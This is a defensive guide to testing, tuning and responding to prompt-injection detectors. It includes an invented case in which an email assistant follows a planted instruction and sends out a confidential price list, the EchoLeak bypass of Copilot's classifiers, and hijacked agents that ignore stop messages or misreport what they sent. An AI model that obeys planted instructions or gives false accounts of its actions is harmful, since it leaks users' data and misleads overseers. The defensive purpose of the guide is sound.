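| Changed threshold | Which attacks the detector flags | Regression run and a new count of false positives |
| Published attack | What attackers know how to do | The published attack, then revised versions of it |
| Confirmed miss | The estimate of how much gets through | Variants of the missed attack |
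| Shift in benign scores | The users, or a model that the provider replaced without notice | Threshold check, then the stored attacks |

After lowering a threshold, an operator can recalculate the last test's results from its saved scores, but they will overstate how many attacks the detector catches at the new threshold. Testers stopped revising an attack once it got past the old threshold, and with a little more work they might have got it past the lower one too.

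Testing with a published attack requires the same care, because the provider may have trained the detector on the attack's exact text. An operator learns more by spending a few hours adapting the attack to its own system.

A service that changes its model every month can't commission an expert test each time. It can start with a regression run and test further only if the result is bad or the change is large. Passing regression runs, however many, shouldn't postpone the next test with new attacks.

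### What the written rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the most specific of the published texts. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's chairs assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, so most organisations that run a detector are outside its scope. It is still a useful guide for them because it lists filtering a model's inputs among the possible safety measures and requires developers to test such measures under adversarial pressure.

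The Code requires signatories to review their safety framework, the document that describes how they assess and limit serious risks, at least every 12 months. They must also update the risk report on their most capable models at least every six months. This requires repeating the full risk assessment, except for parts that are still appropriate. Signatories must do either sooner if there are grounds for it. For the report, the grounds include changes to the model or its use, serious incidents, near misses, and developments that undermine earlier evaluations.

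One exception to the six-month rule applies if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources haven't changed since the last report. An operator shouldn't copy that exception for a detector, because attackers improve even when the system stays the same. Signatories would still have to act on a development that undermined their earlier tests, but they can do so only if someone notices it.

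Under the European Commission's Code, each developer describes and justifies in its own framework when it will run lighter evaluations between the larger ones. It may define these points by elapsed time, computing used in training, stage of development or user access, so two developers can comply while testing at quite different times.

NIST, the US standards agency, lets each organisation decide how often to test. Control CA-8 in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) covers penetration testing. Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing* reproduces the control, which calls for tests at an "organization-defined frequency" on systems that the organisation also selects. Optional additions cover independent testers and red-team exercises. NIST's minor release of the catalogue in August 2025 did not change the wording of CA-8.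 Even "every five years" would count as a defined frequency, so an auditor needs to ask why the organisation chose its interval.

| Text | Interval | Events that prompt a review or test |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 12 months for the framework, and six for reports on the most capable models, with exceptions | Changed models or uses, incidents, near misses, outdated evaluations |
| NIST CA-8 | Chosen by the organisation | None named in the control |
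| OWASP AI Exchange | "Regular evaluation", with no number | Detections and confirmed incidents, which may add new attacks to the tests |

The OWASP AI Exchange also recommends tracking new model versions, changed prompts and changes to detectors. It suggests this for reconstructing incidents, but the same changes can be used as triggers for retesting the detector.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard that national standards bodies had to adopt by 30 September 2026. Its 13 principles include ones on "appropriate testing and evaluation" and "regular security updates, patches and mitigations". Neither heading gives an interval, so an operator that claims conformity has to check its schedule against the detailed provisions under each. A separate ETSI document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformity.

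The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) provides some of the background to the standard. The government intended this voluntary code as a contribution to ETSI's work. Under the code, developers and operators should review their threat models regularly and address the security risks of new settings. A detector's threshold is a setting, so it seems reasonable to address the security risks of changing it too.

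None of these texts provides measurements that support a particular testing interval for attack detectors. The six months in the EU Code is a reporting period, so it doesn't justify testing a detector every six months. An operator that tests every six months and finds half of the still-unknown attacks each time will take about nine months, on average, to discover a new one.

### Certified liveness detectors

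Makers of biometric liveness detectors can have their products tested and certified through outside laboratories. A liveness detector checks that a camera or fingerprint reader has a living person in front of it, not a photograph, a mask or a rubber finger. Laboratory staff present such fakes to the product and count how many it accepts. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to run and report these tests, with a separate error rate for each kind of fake. Each certification scheme sets its own pass mark, because the standard doesn't include one.

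Something similar would help buyers of prompt-injection detectors because, as Shire and Kim noted, some makers report results only on private test sets. An outside laboratory could choose the attacks itself, apply the same pass mark to every product, and report results for each attack family separately.

Even so, a certificate would not replace the operator's own test. It covers one version of a product at the laboratory's settings, while an operator may set another threshold and screen different documents. The tests with physical fakes also don't cover an attacker who bypasses the camera and feeds a false video directly into the software. The range of attacks is wider still for text, because an attacker can reword a prompt thousands of times for less than the price of one good mask. An operator offered a certified detector should ask which version, threshold and attack families were tested,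 and when.

### Pass marks and expiry dates

The operator should write down the pass criteria before testing begins, because once the results are in and a release is waiting, people will find reasons to accept a result that falls slightly short. For example, the detector might have to catch at least 85 of 100 fresh attacks, stay within its false-positive budget on the benign controls, and let through no attack that moves money in the test copy.

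Under the EU Code, acceptance criteria must include a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate what the model can do, later changes, and attackers who get around the safeguards. A margin also helps because test results vary by chance. If an operator needs 85% detection and sets the pass mark at 85 of 100 independent attacks, a detector that really catches only 80% will pass 13% of the time. With a pass mark of 90, it will pass less than 1% of the time, but a detector that really catches 90% will fail 42% of the time. A larger test reduces both errors.

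The criteria should also rule out repeating a failed test until the detector passes. If the pass mark is 85%, the detector that catches 80% of attacks has about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once in three attempts. After a failure, the operator should change something before testing again, and use new attacks.

Test results also need an expiry date, after which nobody may cite them to justify relying on the detector. An older version of the CIS controls contains a simple check of this kind for red-team exercises. The organisation sets a maximum period, and the measure is 1 if the last exercise fell within that period and 0 otherwise. A computer can run this check daily and warn the detector's owner in time to book the next test.

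A test result needs an expiry condition as well as an expiry date, because giving the assistant a new tool can make a two-week-old result useless. Developers who sign the EU Code must state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. An operator can do the same in one line, such as "valid until 31 March, or until the assistant can open web pages".

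### After a failed test

A failed test is rarely a reason to switch the detector off, since catching 60% of attacks is better than catching none. The operator has to decide what the protected system may still do while the detector is weaker than planned.

Lowering the threshold, the score at which the detector flags an input, is the quickest change. It works if the missed attacks scored just below the old threshold, but it also adds false alarms. It helps very little if the missed attacks score lower than ordinary documents, as many planted instructions did in *Confidently Wrong*. The saved scores from the failed test will show which is the case.

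Limiting what the assistant can do helps even if the detector can't recognise the attack at all, because an assistant that can't send money or email can't do so on an attacker's instructions. The OWASP AI Exchange lists reduced functionality, extra filtering, temporary human oversight and returning to an earlier version among the possible responses to a detection. These responses suit a failed test equally well, although returning to an earlier version helps only if that version resists the new attack.

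Human review works for small numbers of transfers. In the hypothetical service, the two analysts could review the 200 largest transfers each day, and the service would have to block the rest, limit their size or accept the risk.

If none of these measures reduces the risk enough, the remaining option is to withdraw the feature. Under the EU Code, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again before proceeding. An operator can follow the same steps for a single feature. It should decide in advance who may withdraw the feature and set an end date for every temporary measure. Without an end date, temporary human review may still be running a year later with only half the staff it needs.

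### An example schedule

The following schedule is an example for the invented service, which can move money. No standard prescribes these intervals.

| When | Test | What a good result allows |
|---|---|---|
| Every night | 200 stored attacks and 1,000 stored benign prompts, through every route | Normal operation until the next night |
| Every week | Automated attacker against a test copy | No change to the expiry date |
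| Every release | The release checks, with fresh attacks for a major update | Release |
| Every 90 days | Fresh attacks by experts, with different testers or methods each time | Reliance on the detector for another 120 days |
| Every year | Outside team attacks the whole system | Continued use of the quarterly tests as the main evidence |

The 120 days leave a month for a late test or a slow report. A company whose assistant only summarises public web pages for its own staff has much less to lose, and could reasonably keep the nightly run and replace the quarterly expert test with a yearly one. A bank might test every month, at least until two or three tests in a row find nothing new.

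## When does a detection become an incident, and what happens then?

Most detection events stay in the log. A few reach a person as alerts, and fewer still turn out to be incidents that the organisation has to contain and repair. The operator should set the criteria for escalating a case beforehand, because otherwise the analyst on duty has to invent them during an attack.

### From detection event to incident

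*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of NIST's incident guide, SP 800-61. It uses a definition from US law, under which an incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate laws, security policies or acceptable-use policies.

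Taken literally, the last part of the definition would make every blocked jailbreak an incident wherever the terms of use forbid jailbreaks. The invented service blocks 50 attacks a day at its strictest setting, so it would record more than 18,000 incidents a year. Nelson and colleagues expect each organisation to apply its own incident criteria and to consider known false positives before declaring an incident. An operator can therefore count only attacks that got past its controls, or are likely to, as incidents.

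A single blocked attempt usually needs only a log entry. The input never reached the model, so there is nothing to contain or restore. Some successful attacks also need only a log entry. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) advises companies to teach staff that not every successful prompt injection needs reporting. Someone who makes a support chatbot answer in rhyme has overridden its instructions but hasn't hurt anyone. But a blocked request that names a confidential project deserves an alert, because the sender may already have inside information.

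Repeated probing calls for a stronger response than a single detection because the attacker may be learning from each refusal. In an example alert rule from OWASP, the system suspends the API key (the credential that a customer's software uses) and notifies the person on call if more than 50 inputs from one network address fail content checks within ten minutes. There is no evidence that 50 suits every service, and a much lower threshold may work when the operator can identify individual users. For example, suppose the invented service has 50,000 harmless users who each send 20 requests a day. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% and errors are independent, one of these users would get three or more false flags in a single day about once every 18 days.

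In practice, a detector's errors aren't independent, so someone who spends an afternoon asking about prompt injection could easily get three false flags. The rule should ignore near-identical inputs and trigger an alert rather than an automatic suspension. The rule also misses attackers who use many accounts, which is why OWASP recommends looking for similar prompts from different users.

A rate limit gives the operator more time to notice probing. In the OWASP AI Exchange's example, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about 167 hours at one a minute. An attacker with 100 accounts would need less than two hours, unless the operator also caps total use across accounts.

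Any attack that has caused harm, or still threatens to, is an incident, whatever score the detector gave it. A flag on an agent with access to data deserves more attention than the same flag on a chatbot, because the agent can act within seconds and may keep acting while someone reads the alert.

### Choosing a response

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends automatic containment for critical incidents, immediate human review for serious ones and a queue for the rest. The table combines this advice with the Exchange's emphasis on confidence and impact to give rules that an operator could adapt. The individual entries are a matter of judgement.

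| Possible impact | Low confidence | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible, such as an odd reply from a public chatbot | Log | Log | Block and log |
| Moderate, such as exposure of one user's own data | Log and watch the session | Restrict tools and queue for review | Block and queue for review |
| Severe, such as a payment or access to many people's data | Hold the action until a person decides | Pause the session and call a person immediately | Contain automatically and call the responder on duty |

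A high detector score alone rarely justifies high confidence. In the invented service, only 33% of the requests above the highest threshold are attacks. Other evidence can raise that share quickly. Suppose flagged requests still reach the assistant, which then sends an email nobody asked for in 20% of attacks and 0.1% of false alarms. With 50 attacks and 100 false alarms a day, ten attacks and 0.1 false alarms would produce such an email. About 99% of the requests with both a high score and an unrequested email would be attacks, which is enough for automatic containment.

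After declaring an incident, the operator has to rank it against the others. OWASP suggests scoring each kind of impact from 1 to 4 and using the highest score. An incident with a 4 for data and 1s and 2s elsewhere is therefore critical, even though its average might be below 2. But an incident with one 3 gets the same rank as an incident with five 3s. Nelson and colleagues suggest further factors that could separate them, including the importance of the affected system, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organisation can recover. They advise against handling incidents in order of arrival.

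### From grouping to review

The responder first groups related events. Forty flags from one session are probably one case, and so are 14 flags on copies of the same document in 14 people's folders. Grouping only by user would split the second case into 14 and treat the people who received the document as suspects. Nelson and colleagues also advise looking for signs of the attack on targets not yet known to be affected, because a superficial search may let it continue there unnoticed.

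Containment depends on what the system can do. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists separate measures for different designs. For a plain chatbot, they include stricter input checks and content filters. For a system with memory, the responder isolates the session and resets the memory. For a system that retrieves documents, the responder quarantines the source. For an agent, the responder disables tools and tightens authorisation. In the framework's sample division of duties, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does the work, and the legal team advises.

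Evidence can disappear during containment, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies first. That order is hard to follow when an agent is sending an email every few seconds. The responder can pause the agent and revoke its credentials immediately, since neither step has to erase anything. The copies can then be made before anyone resets memory or deletes documents. They should include the model's original outputs, because the same prompt may produce a different answer if it is run again. Investigators who use an AI tool to summarise the evidence should run it in an isolated environment, since hidden instructions in the evidence may work on that tool too.

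Finding the cause means asking why the attack got as far as it did. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes between causes such as design flaws, badly implemented controls, operational failures and new attack techniques. The right fix depends on the cause, so retraining the detector would not help if someone had accidentally disabled it.

Before restoring the service, the team should try to reproduce the attack against the repaired version. It can then bring features back in stages, with extra monitoring. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a review within one to two weeks of resolution, focused on improvements instead of blame. Nelson and colleagues note that recovery often takes weeks or months, and that teams should often share lessons as soon as they learn them. For example, an investigator who finds on the first day that the detector skips attachments should tell other teams that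 day.

### Stopping an agent

A hijacked agent may be following the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. A message telling it to stop may not work, because the same model processes that message as more text. Even if the agent responds that it will stop, it may already have started a background task or passed the attacker's instructions to another agent.

The OWASP AI Exchange advises containing an agent through the surrounding infrastructure, without relying on the agent's cooperation. If the operator revokes the agent's credential for the mail server, the server rejects the next request whatever the model writes. Isolating the session cuts it off from files, other agents and shared memory. The operator can also disable a tool or terminate the process that runs the agent.

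These measures need preparation. If every user's agent shares one mail credential, revoking it stops the assistant for the whole company, so the responder may hesitate to do it. Separate credentials for each session avoid that problem. Some systems accept a revoked credential until it expires, so the operator should test how long revocation takes to work. Persistent memory should also be checked, because an instruction stored there could hijack the next session.

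An agent's explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, stated reasoning is model output and may not accurately record the model's internal computation. Investigators should reconstruct the incident from inputs, outputs and actions. If the agent reports that it sent no messages but the mail server recorded one, they should rely on the server's record.

### A mail assistant, minute by minute

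In this invented case, a company's assistant can read email, search shared files and send messages. The detector scores incoming email while the assistant works, so users don't have to wait. One morning, a message that seems to come from a supplier contains a hidden instruction.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | An employee asks the assistant to summarise her new email. |
| 09:00:04 | The assistant reads the supplier's message, and the detector receives a copy. |
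| 09:00:07 | The assistant finds a confidential price list and emails it to an outside address. |
| 09:00:09 | The detector gives the message a score of 0.97. The threshold is 0.80. |
| 09:00:10 | Because a tool call followed the flagged message, the system pauses the session, revokes its credentials and saves the conversation, tool calls and memory. |
| 09:01 | The responder on duty receives an alert with a link to the playbook, the written steps for this type of incident. |
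| 09:05 | The responder sees that the employee asked only for a summary, and declares an incident. |
| 09:09 | A search finds the message in 14 mailboxes. Assistants have read it in three of them, including the employee's. |
| 09:12 | The responder quarantines all copies, isolates the other two sessions and stops every assistant from sending email. |
| 09:25 | The mail server's records show that one price list left the company. The other two assistants sent nothing. |
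| 10:40 | Engineers identify the cause. The assistant could act before the detector had finished, and could email outsiders without asking the user. |
| 12:30 | The engineers have corrected both faults in a test copy. The original message and several reworded versions no longer produce an email. |
| 14:00 | A tenth of the staff get the corrected assistant, with new credentials. |
| 16:30 | Everyone has it back, and the team continues extra monitoring for a week. |

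The responder rates the data impact at 4, so the incident is critical. For critical incidents, OWASP gives example targets of less than 15 minutes for initial containment, four hours for removing the cause and eight hours for restoring the service. The company meets all three and still loses the price list, because the assistant sent it three seconds after reading the message. Faster responders couldn't have prevented that. Making tool calls wait for the detector would have prevented it and would have delayed this message by about five seconds.

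The automatic response at 09:00:10 was still useful because it stopped the assistant from sending anything else during the nearly twelve minutes before the responder disabled email for everyone. The other two sessions had no such protection. The detector had presumably flagged the message there too, but no tool call had followed. The playbook should now require the system to pause every session that has read a message involved in an automatic containment.

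The responder left the employee's own account open because she had done nothing wrong and suspending her would have deprived the investigation of a witness. The legal team decides separately whom the company has to notify.

### The three guides compared

| | NIST SP 800-61 Rev. 3 | OWASP | Coalition for Secure AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All cybersecurity incidents | Generative AI, including harm without an attacker | AI systems, with attention to their architecture |
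| Setting priorities | Risk factors that each organisation selects | Highest impact score from 1 to 4 | Severity, extent, legal exposure and effect on customers |
| Timing | Left to the organisation | Example targets for critical incidents | Review one to two weeks after resolution |
| Most useful for | Policy, authority and coordination | Alert rules and severity | Containment, evidence and sample playbooks |

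The NIST revision replaced a 2012 incident handling guide and no longer gives detailed procedures because, according to Nelson and colleagues, they change too often and vary too much between organisations for one static publication. An operator that follows only the revision will know that somebody needs authority to shut a service down, but not how to contain a hijacked agent.

OWASP's guide is for security staff who lack deep knowledge of generative AI, and it supplements their existing procedures. OWASP defines an AI incident as any behaviour of an AI system that leads to unintended, harmful or risk-raising outcomes. One of its examples is Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a passenger incorrect information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. No attack detector would have flagged that conversation, so an organisation that counts only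 the incidents its detector finds will undercount AI incidents as OWASP defines them.

The Coalition for Secure AI maps its advice to the NIST revision, so an organisation can use both with one incident plan. It also offers sample playbooks, including one for prompt injections that arrive through several channels. A playbook should state how to recognise the incident and judge its severity, which containment and recovery steps to take, and what to tell the people affected.

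The three documents record expert judgement. OWASP's 15 minutes and 50 failed checks are examples, and an operator should test whether its own staff can meet such targets. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises and drills that measure response times. A drill would show, for instance, whether staff can still revoke the assistant's credentials when one person is on holiday.

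### When the detector was wrong

A false alarm can deprive a user of an answer, a payment or an account, so they need a way to object. The notice should tell the user that an automatic check stopped the request and how to ask for a review. It shouldn't give the score or the phrase that triggered the flag, because an attacker could use them to revise the next attempt. Someone who didn't make the original decision should handle the appeal, within a period that suits the harm, such as hours for a customer waiting for a payment.

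If the appeal succeeds, the operator should release the request, lift any restriction on the account and correct the record so that the false flag doesn't count towards a later suspension. The operator should also look for similar mistakes, because a detector that blocked one nurse's question about overdoses may have blocked other nurses' questions too.

Reviewing appeals takes less time than reviewing every alert. If 2% of about 1,000 falsely flagged users appealed each day, and each case took five minutes, the invented service would need about 100 minutes of an analyst's time. But the number of appeals is a poor measure of the number of errors, since most people will rephrase the request or give up, and some never learn they were flagged. A job applicant can't appeal if the recruiter's assistant sets their application aside and nobody tells them, which is another reason to send every flagged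 application to a recruiter.

### EchoLeak and attacks that outsiders report

A missed attack produces no detection event, so the operator often learns of it from someone else. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw they called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can draw on a user's email, files and chats. An attacker could have used the flaw to steal information without the user clicking on anything. OWASP notes that the attack bypassed the classifiers meant to catch prompt injections.

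The repair took about five months. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft first tried and failed to contain the flaw by blocking its pathways across the affected applications. The company had a fix ready by April but delayed it after finding further vulnerabilities in May. Aim Security co-founder Adir Gruss said the total time was on the "very high side" for such a flaw.

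Aim Security and Microsoft kept the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot confidential until it was fixed, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*. Microsoft then published an advisory on the same day as Aim Security's report and rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's score as 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale. Microsoft applied the fix itself, so customers had nothing to install.

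Microsoft also stated, based on its own investigation, that nobody had exploited the flaw and that no customers were affected. The classifiers that failed to stop the attack would have been little help in finding earlier uses of it, but the statement may well be true, since a provider can search its records once it knows what an attack looks like.

Confidentiality kept the method from other attackers, but it also prevented customers from limiting what Copilot could read while the flaw was open. Nelson and colleagues recommend that supplier contracts cover disclosure of vulnerabilities and incidents. An operator could ask for early warning of any serious flaw whose risk it can reduce by changing its own settings, even if the supplier withholds the details.

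An operator also needs its own channel for reports from outside. Nelson and colleagues advise monitoring such reports carefully and taking them seriously. The team should reproduce the attack in a test copy, contain it, and search old records for earlier uses. It should then invite the person who found the attack to test the fix. Microsoft's failed attempts at containment are a good reason to keep a case open after the first fix goes live.

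If quarterly tests take an average of 135 days to find a new attack, as in the earlier example, a five-month repair more than doubles the time the attack works.

### Automatic blocking and human review

Automatic responses are fast and work at night. If the invented service's analysts leave at six in the evening, an alert that arrives just afterwards waits about 15 hours. But if the service automatically suspended an account after every flag at its strictest setting, two in three suspensions would be wrong. Analysts can consider the context of each flag if they have time.

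A sensible division is to automate steps that are quick to reverse, such as pausing a session or holding an email, and leave account suspensions, deletions and public statements to people. Nelson and colleagues recommend that responders always be able to choose containment measures manually, even when some are automated. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests using agents to monitor other agents that act too quickly for human review, but warns that a monitoring agent is itself a target and needs limited privileges.

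Analysts can also develop alert fatigue. Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring all alarms. A supervisor can measure this by adding known attacks to the queue without telling the analysts which they are. If the analysts recognise 14 of 20, the review catches about 70%, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. At the service's strictest setting, the detector flags 50% of attacks. If an analyst had to confirm every flag, and analysts caught 70% of the flagged attacks, the two steps together would stop only 35% of all attacks.

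Attackers can make the fatigue worse by triggering false alarms on purpose. The two analysts can read all 150 daily alerts at the strictest setting. If someone added 2,000 harmless requests worded like attacks, the analysts would have time to read only 200 of the 2,150 alerts, and a random selection would include about five of the 50 real attacks. Grouping alerts by account would reduce the 2,000 to one case if they came from one account. If they came from many accounts, the operator could group similar texts and have analysts first review requests that can move money or data.

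Someone could also provoke false alarms to harm another user. If the system suspends the recipient whenever a suspicious email arrives, anyone who knows an employee's address can shut down that employee's assistant. When the detector flags planted instructions, the system should therefore automatically quarantine the message and pause the affected session, without penalising the recipient.

### What closed cases change

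When responders close a case, they should record whether the input was an attack, whether it caused harm and how they knew. They must be able to answer "undetermined". If they close every unclear case as a false alarm, the operator will overestimate its false-positive rate and raise the threshold unnecessarily.

Operators can use closed cases to check whether the lowest-scoring alerts are worth reading. Suppose analysts spend five minutes on each of 1,500 such alerts in a month and find six attacks. That takes 125 hours and costs $7,500 at $60 an hour, or $1,250 per attack found. The work is worthwhile if an average miss costs $5,000, but if it costs $200, the operator should raise the alert threshold and let the system handle these requests automatically.

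Confirmed false alarms belong in the set of hard benign inputs. Adding them to the calibration set would distort the threshold, because that set needs to be a random sample of benign traffic. With 10,000 benign inputs and a false-positive budget of 0.1%, ten inputs may score above the threshold. If the operator adds 50 confirmed false alarms, 60 of the 10,050 inputs score above it, and the threshold has to rise until only ten do. The false-positive rate on live traffic would then fall to about 0.017%, but detection in the invented service would drop from 70% towards 50%.

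The operator should add a confirmed attack and reworded versions of it to the stored tests, and keep some of these out of training. It shouldn't lower the threshold because of one memorable miss, since many ordinary documents may score higher than that attack did. The threshold wasn't the problem in the mail assistant's case, so the new test should check that no email leaves before the detector has returned a score. The operator can then add this test to the nightly run.

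## What must the records contain, and who must be told?

The responder in the mail assistant's case worked out what had happened within minutes because the system had saved the conversation and the tool calls. An auditor or a customer's lawyer may ask about the same case a year later. By then the provider will probably have retrained the detector, and the responder may have left the company, so someone else must be able to work out what happened from the records alone.

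### One record, field by field

The record below describes the supplier's message. Most of its fields come from the OWASP AI Exchange's logging suggestions, but the threshold and detector configuration are additions.

| Field | Example | What a later reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Message read 09:00:04 UTC, score returned 09:00:09 | Whether the assistant could act before the detector had finished |
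| Session and actor | Session 5512, employee 2041, text from an outside sender | Whose assistant was involved, and that she didn't write the instruction |
| Input | Hash of the message, with a link to an encrypted copy | Whether a message in another mailbox is identical |
| Score | 0.97 | How far above the threshold the message was |
| Threshold in force | 0.80 | Why the system flagged it |
| Detector | Version 4.2, configuration 31 | Which software would reproduce the score |
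| Protected model | Model version, system prompt 12, sampling settings | What the assistant was running when it followed the instruction |
| Tool calls | File search, then a price list emailed outside at 09:00:07 without human approval | What the attack achieved |
| Action taken | Session paused and credentials revoked at 09:00:10 | Whether the automatic response worked |
| Reviewer | Responder 7, at 09:05 | Who judged the case, and when the company knew |
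| Decision and reason | Incident: the user asked only for a summary, but a file left the company | Whether the judgement was reasonable on the evidence at the time |

Nobody can explain a decision from a record that lacks the threshold and the versions in use at the time. Suppose a message scored 0.78 on Monday and was blocked, and another scored 0.78 on Wednesday and was allowed. If the operator raised the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80 on Tuesday, the system applied the threshold correctly both times. A reader who has only the scores can't tell this from a fault or tampering. Rescoring the messages doesn't help if the detector has since changed and now gives both 0.91. Storing the threshold in every record takes a few bytes and spares the reader from matching timestamps against old settings files.

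A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the text. Comparing hashes shows whether two texts are identical, but a single extra space produces a different hash, so an investigator can't use hashes to find reworded copies. Hashing is also a poor way to hide short texts, because anyone can hash a list of likely names or account numbers and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

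The operator should write a shorter version of this record, without any text, for every request that the detector doesn't flag. If an attack gets through, its record shows whether the detector gave it too low a score, such as 0.41, or never scored it because the request bypassed the detector, in which case retraining wouldn't help. A million one-kilobyte records a day take up about 365 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store.

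The reviewer's name and decision may still not be enough to show how the review was done. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. For example, a log might show that one analyst closed 300 alerts in an hour, which is 12 seconds per alert, so the analyst probably didn't read them. Recording which evidence the analyst opened, and when, would reveal the problem, but it would also create a detailed record of an employee's work, so access to it needs limits.

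### Who changed the threshold, and who accepted the risk

The log record shows that the threshold was 0.80, but an auditor also needs to know why. A second record, with one entry for each change, should supply the reason. For example:

- **Change:** threshold raised from 0.75 to 0.80 on 6 October at 14:00 UTC, in configuration 31.
- **Requested by:** the lead analyst, because of too many false alarms.
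- **Evidence:** on 10,000 benign messages, false flags fell from 21 to 10. On 200 test attacks, detections fell from 164 to 152.
- **Remaining risk:** about 6% more of such attacks will get through.
- **Accepted by:** the head of sales, whose staff use the assistant, until 31 March.

Organisations are most likely to leave out the last line. Analysts want fewer alerts and product teams want fewer complaints, so both have reasons to raise a threshold. The person who accepts the additional missed attacks should be someone accountable for the losses.

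The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models requires developers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, but the division is useful for other operators too. In the example, the head of sales would own the risk, the security team would support and monitor the decision, internal audit would provide assurance, and a committee of senior managers would oversee all three. In a company of ten people, one person may have to do several of these jobs, but the person who requests a change shouldn't be the only one to approve it.

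The system should also log the live threshold automatically so that an auditor can compare it with the approved one. The OWASP AI Exchange points out that an unapproved change may be a mistake or a sign of an intruder. But a log can't record anything after someone switches it off, as happened with Anthropic's contractor traffic. If the detector sends a short message every minute to a separate monitoring system, missing messages will reveal the gap.

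### How to make tampering visible

Anyone who can edit the log can change a score or delete the record of an embarrassing decision. Tamper-evident logging lets a later reader notice such changes, though it doesn't prevent them. It works in six steps.

1. The system writes each record in a fixed format, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
2. It calculates a hash of the record. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 256 bits long, and changing a score from 0.97 to 0.79 gives a completely different one.
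3. It includes the previous hash in the calculation. If r_n is the nth record and H is the hash function, then h_n = H(h_(n−1), r_n). Changing record 500 therefore changes the hash of every record after it.
4. It signs the hash with a private key that neither the assistant nor the log's administrators can read.
5. It sends the latest hash to an outside time-stamping authority. The authority returns a signed statement that this hash existed at that time, in a format set by the internet standard RFC 3161. It receives only the hash, so it never sees a prompt.
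6. An auditor recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signatures and timestamps.

The outside timestamp matters because the first four steps don't stop an insider who obtains the signing key. That person could alter record 500, recalculate the rest of the chain and sign it again, but the new chain wouldn't match a timestamp issued before the alteration. One timestamp covers all earlier records, so the invented service could request one an hour instead of a million a day, though an insider could still rewrite up to an hour of recent records. The OWASP AI Exchange describes a stricter arrangement that signs every event and pairs each signature with an independent timestamp, which may be worth the effort for payments and incidents.

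A valid chain proves that nobody has altered the records since the timestamp, but not that they were accurate or complete to begin with. The chain would still be valid if the software had recorded the wrong threshold or failed to log an event. The best way to find such errors is to compare the log with records from another system, such as the mail server.

The chain also can't prove that the model would behave the same way again, because a language model may give different outputs for the same input. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends that each signature cover the input, the model version and the parameters together with the output. Even then, if the mail assistant follows the planted instruction 20% of the time, ten reruns have an 11% chance of all being harmless, so a supplier can't use such a result to show that the log is wrong. The detector's score is usually repeatable, so an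 auditor with the old version of the detector can check it directly.

### Keeping prompts without keeping everything

Prompts can contain medical questions, salaries and other people's emails. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the AI Act in July, leaves the GDPR's rules in place. But an operator that deletes every unflagged prompt immediately cannot study the attacks its detector missed. Operators can limit this conflict in several ways, each with a different drawback.

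Redaction replaces names, addresses and account numbers with placeholders, which is useful for the copies that analysts read every day. However, it would also remove the outside address that received the price list, which is both personal data and the best evidence in the case. The detector may also score a redacted prompt differently from the original, so the operator can't rely on redacted prompts to set a threshold.

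Short retention keeps the full text but deletes it soon. If the invented service kept all its prompts for seven days, it would hold about 7 million. At the 0.1% setting, where the detector misses 30 attacks a day, about 210 of those prompts would be missed attacks. That is plenty for investigating an attack discovered quickly. But in the earlier example of quarterly tests, a new attack stayed unknown for 135 days on average, and by then the service would have deleted the records of all but the last week of its use.

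With sampling, the operator keeps a small random share of prompts for longer. A 1% sample kept for 180 days would contain about 1.8 million prompts and 54 missed attacks. If someone had used the new attack five times a day for those 135 days, the sample would contain about seven of the 675 copies, with a 0.1% chance of containing none. If someone had used it ten times in all, the chance of the sample containing none would be 90%. A sample can therefore reveal a widespread attack, but the operator can't use it to reassure a particular customer.

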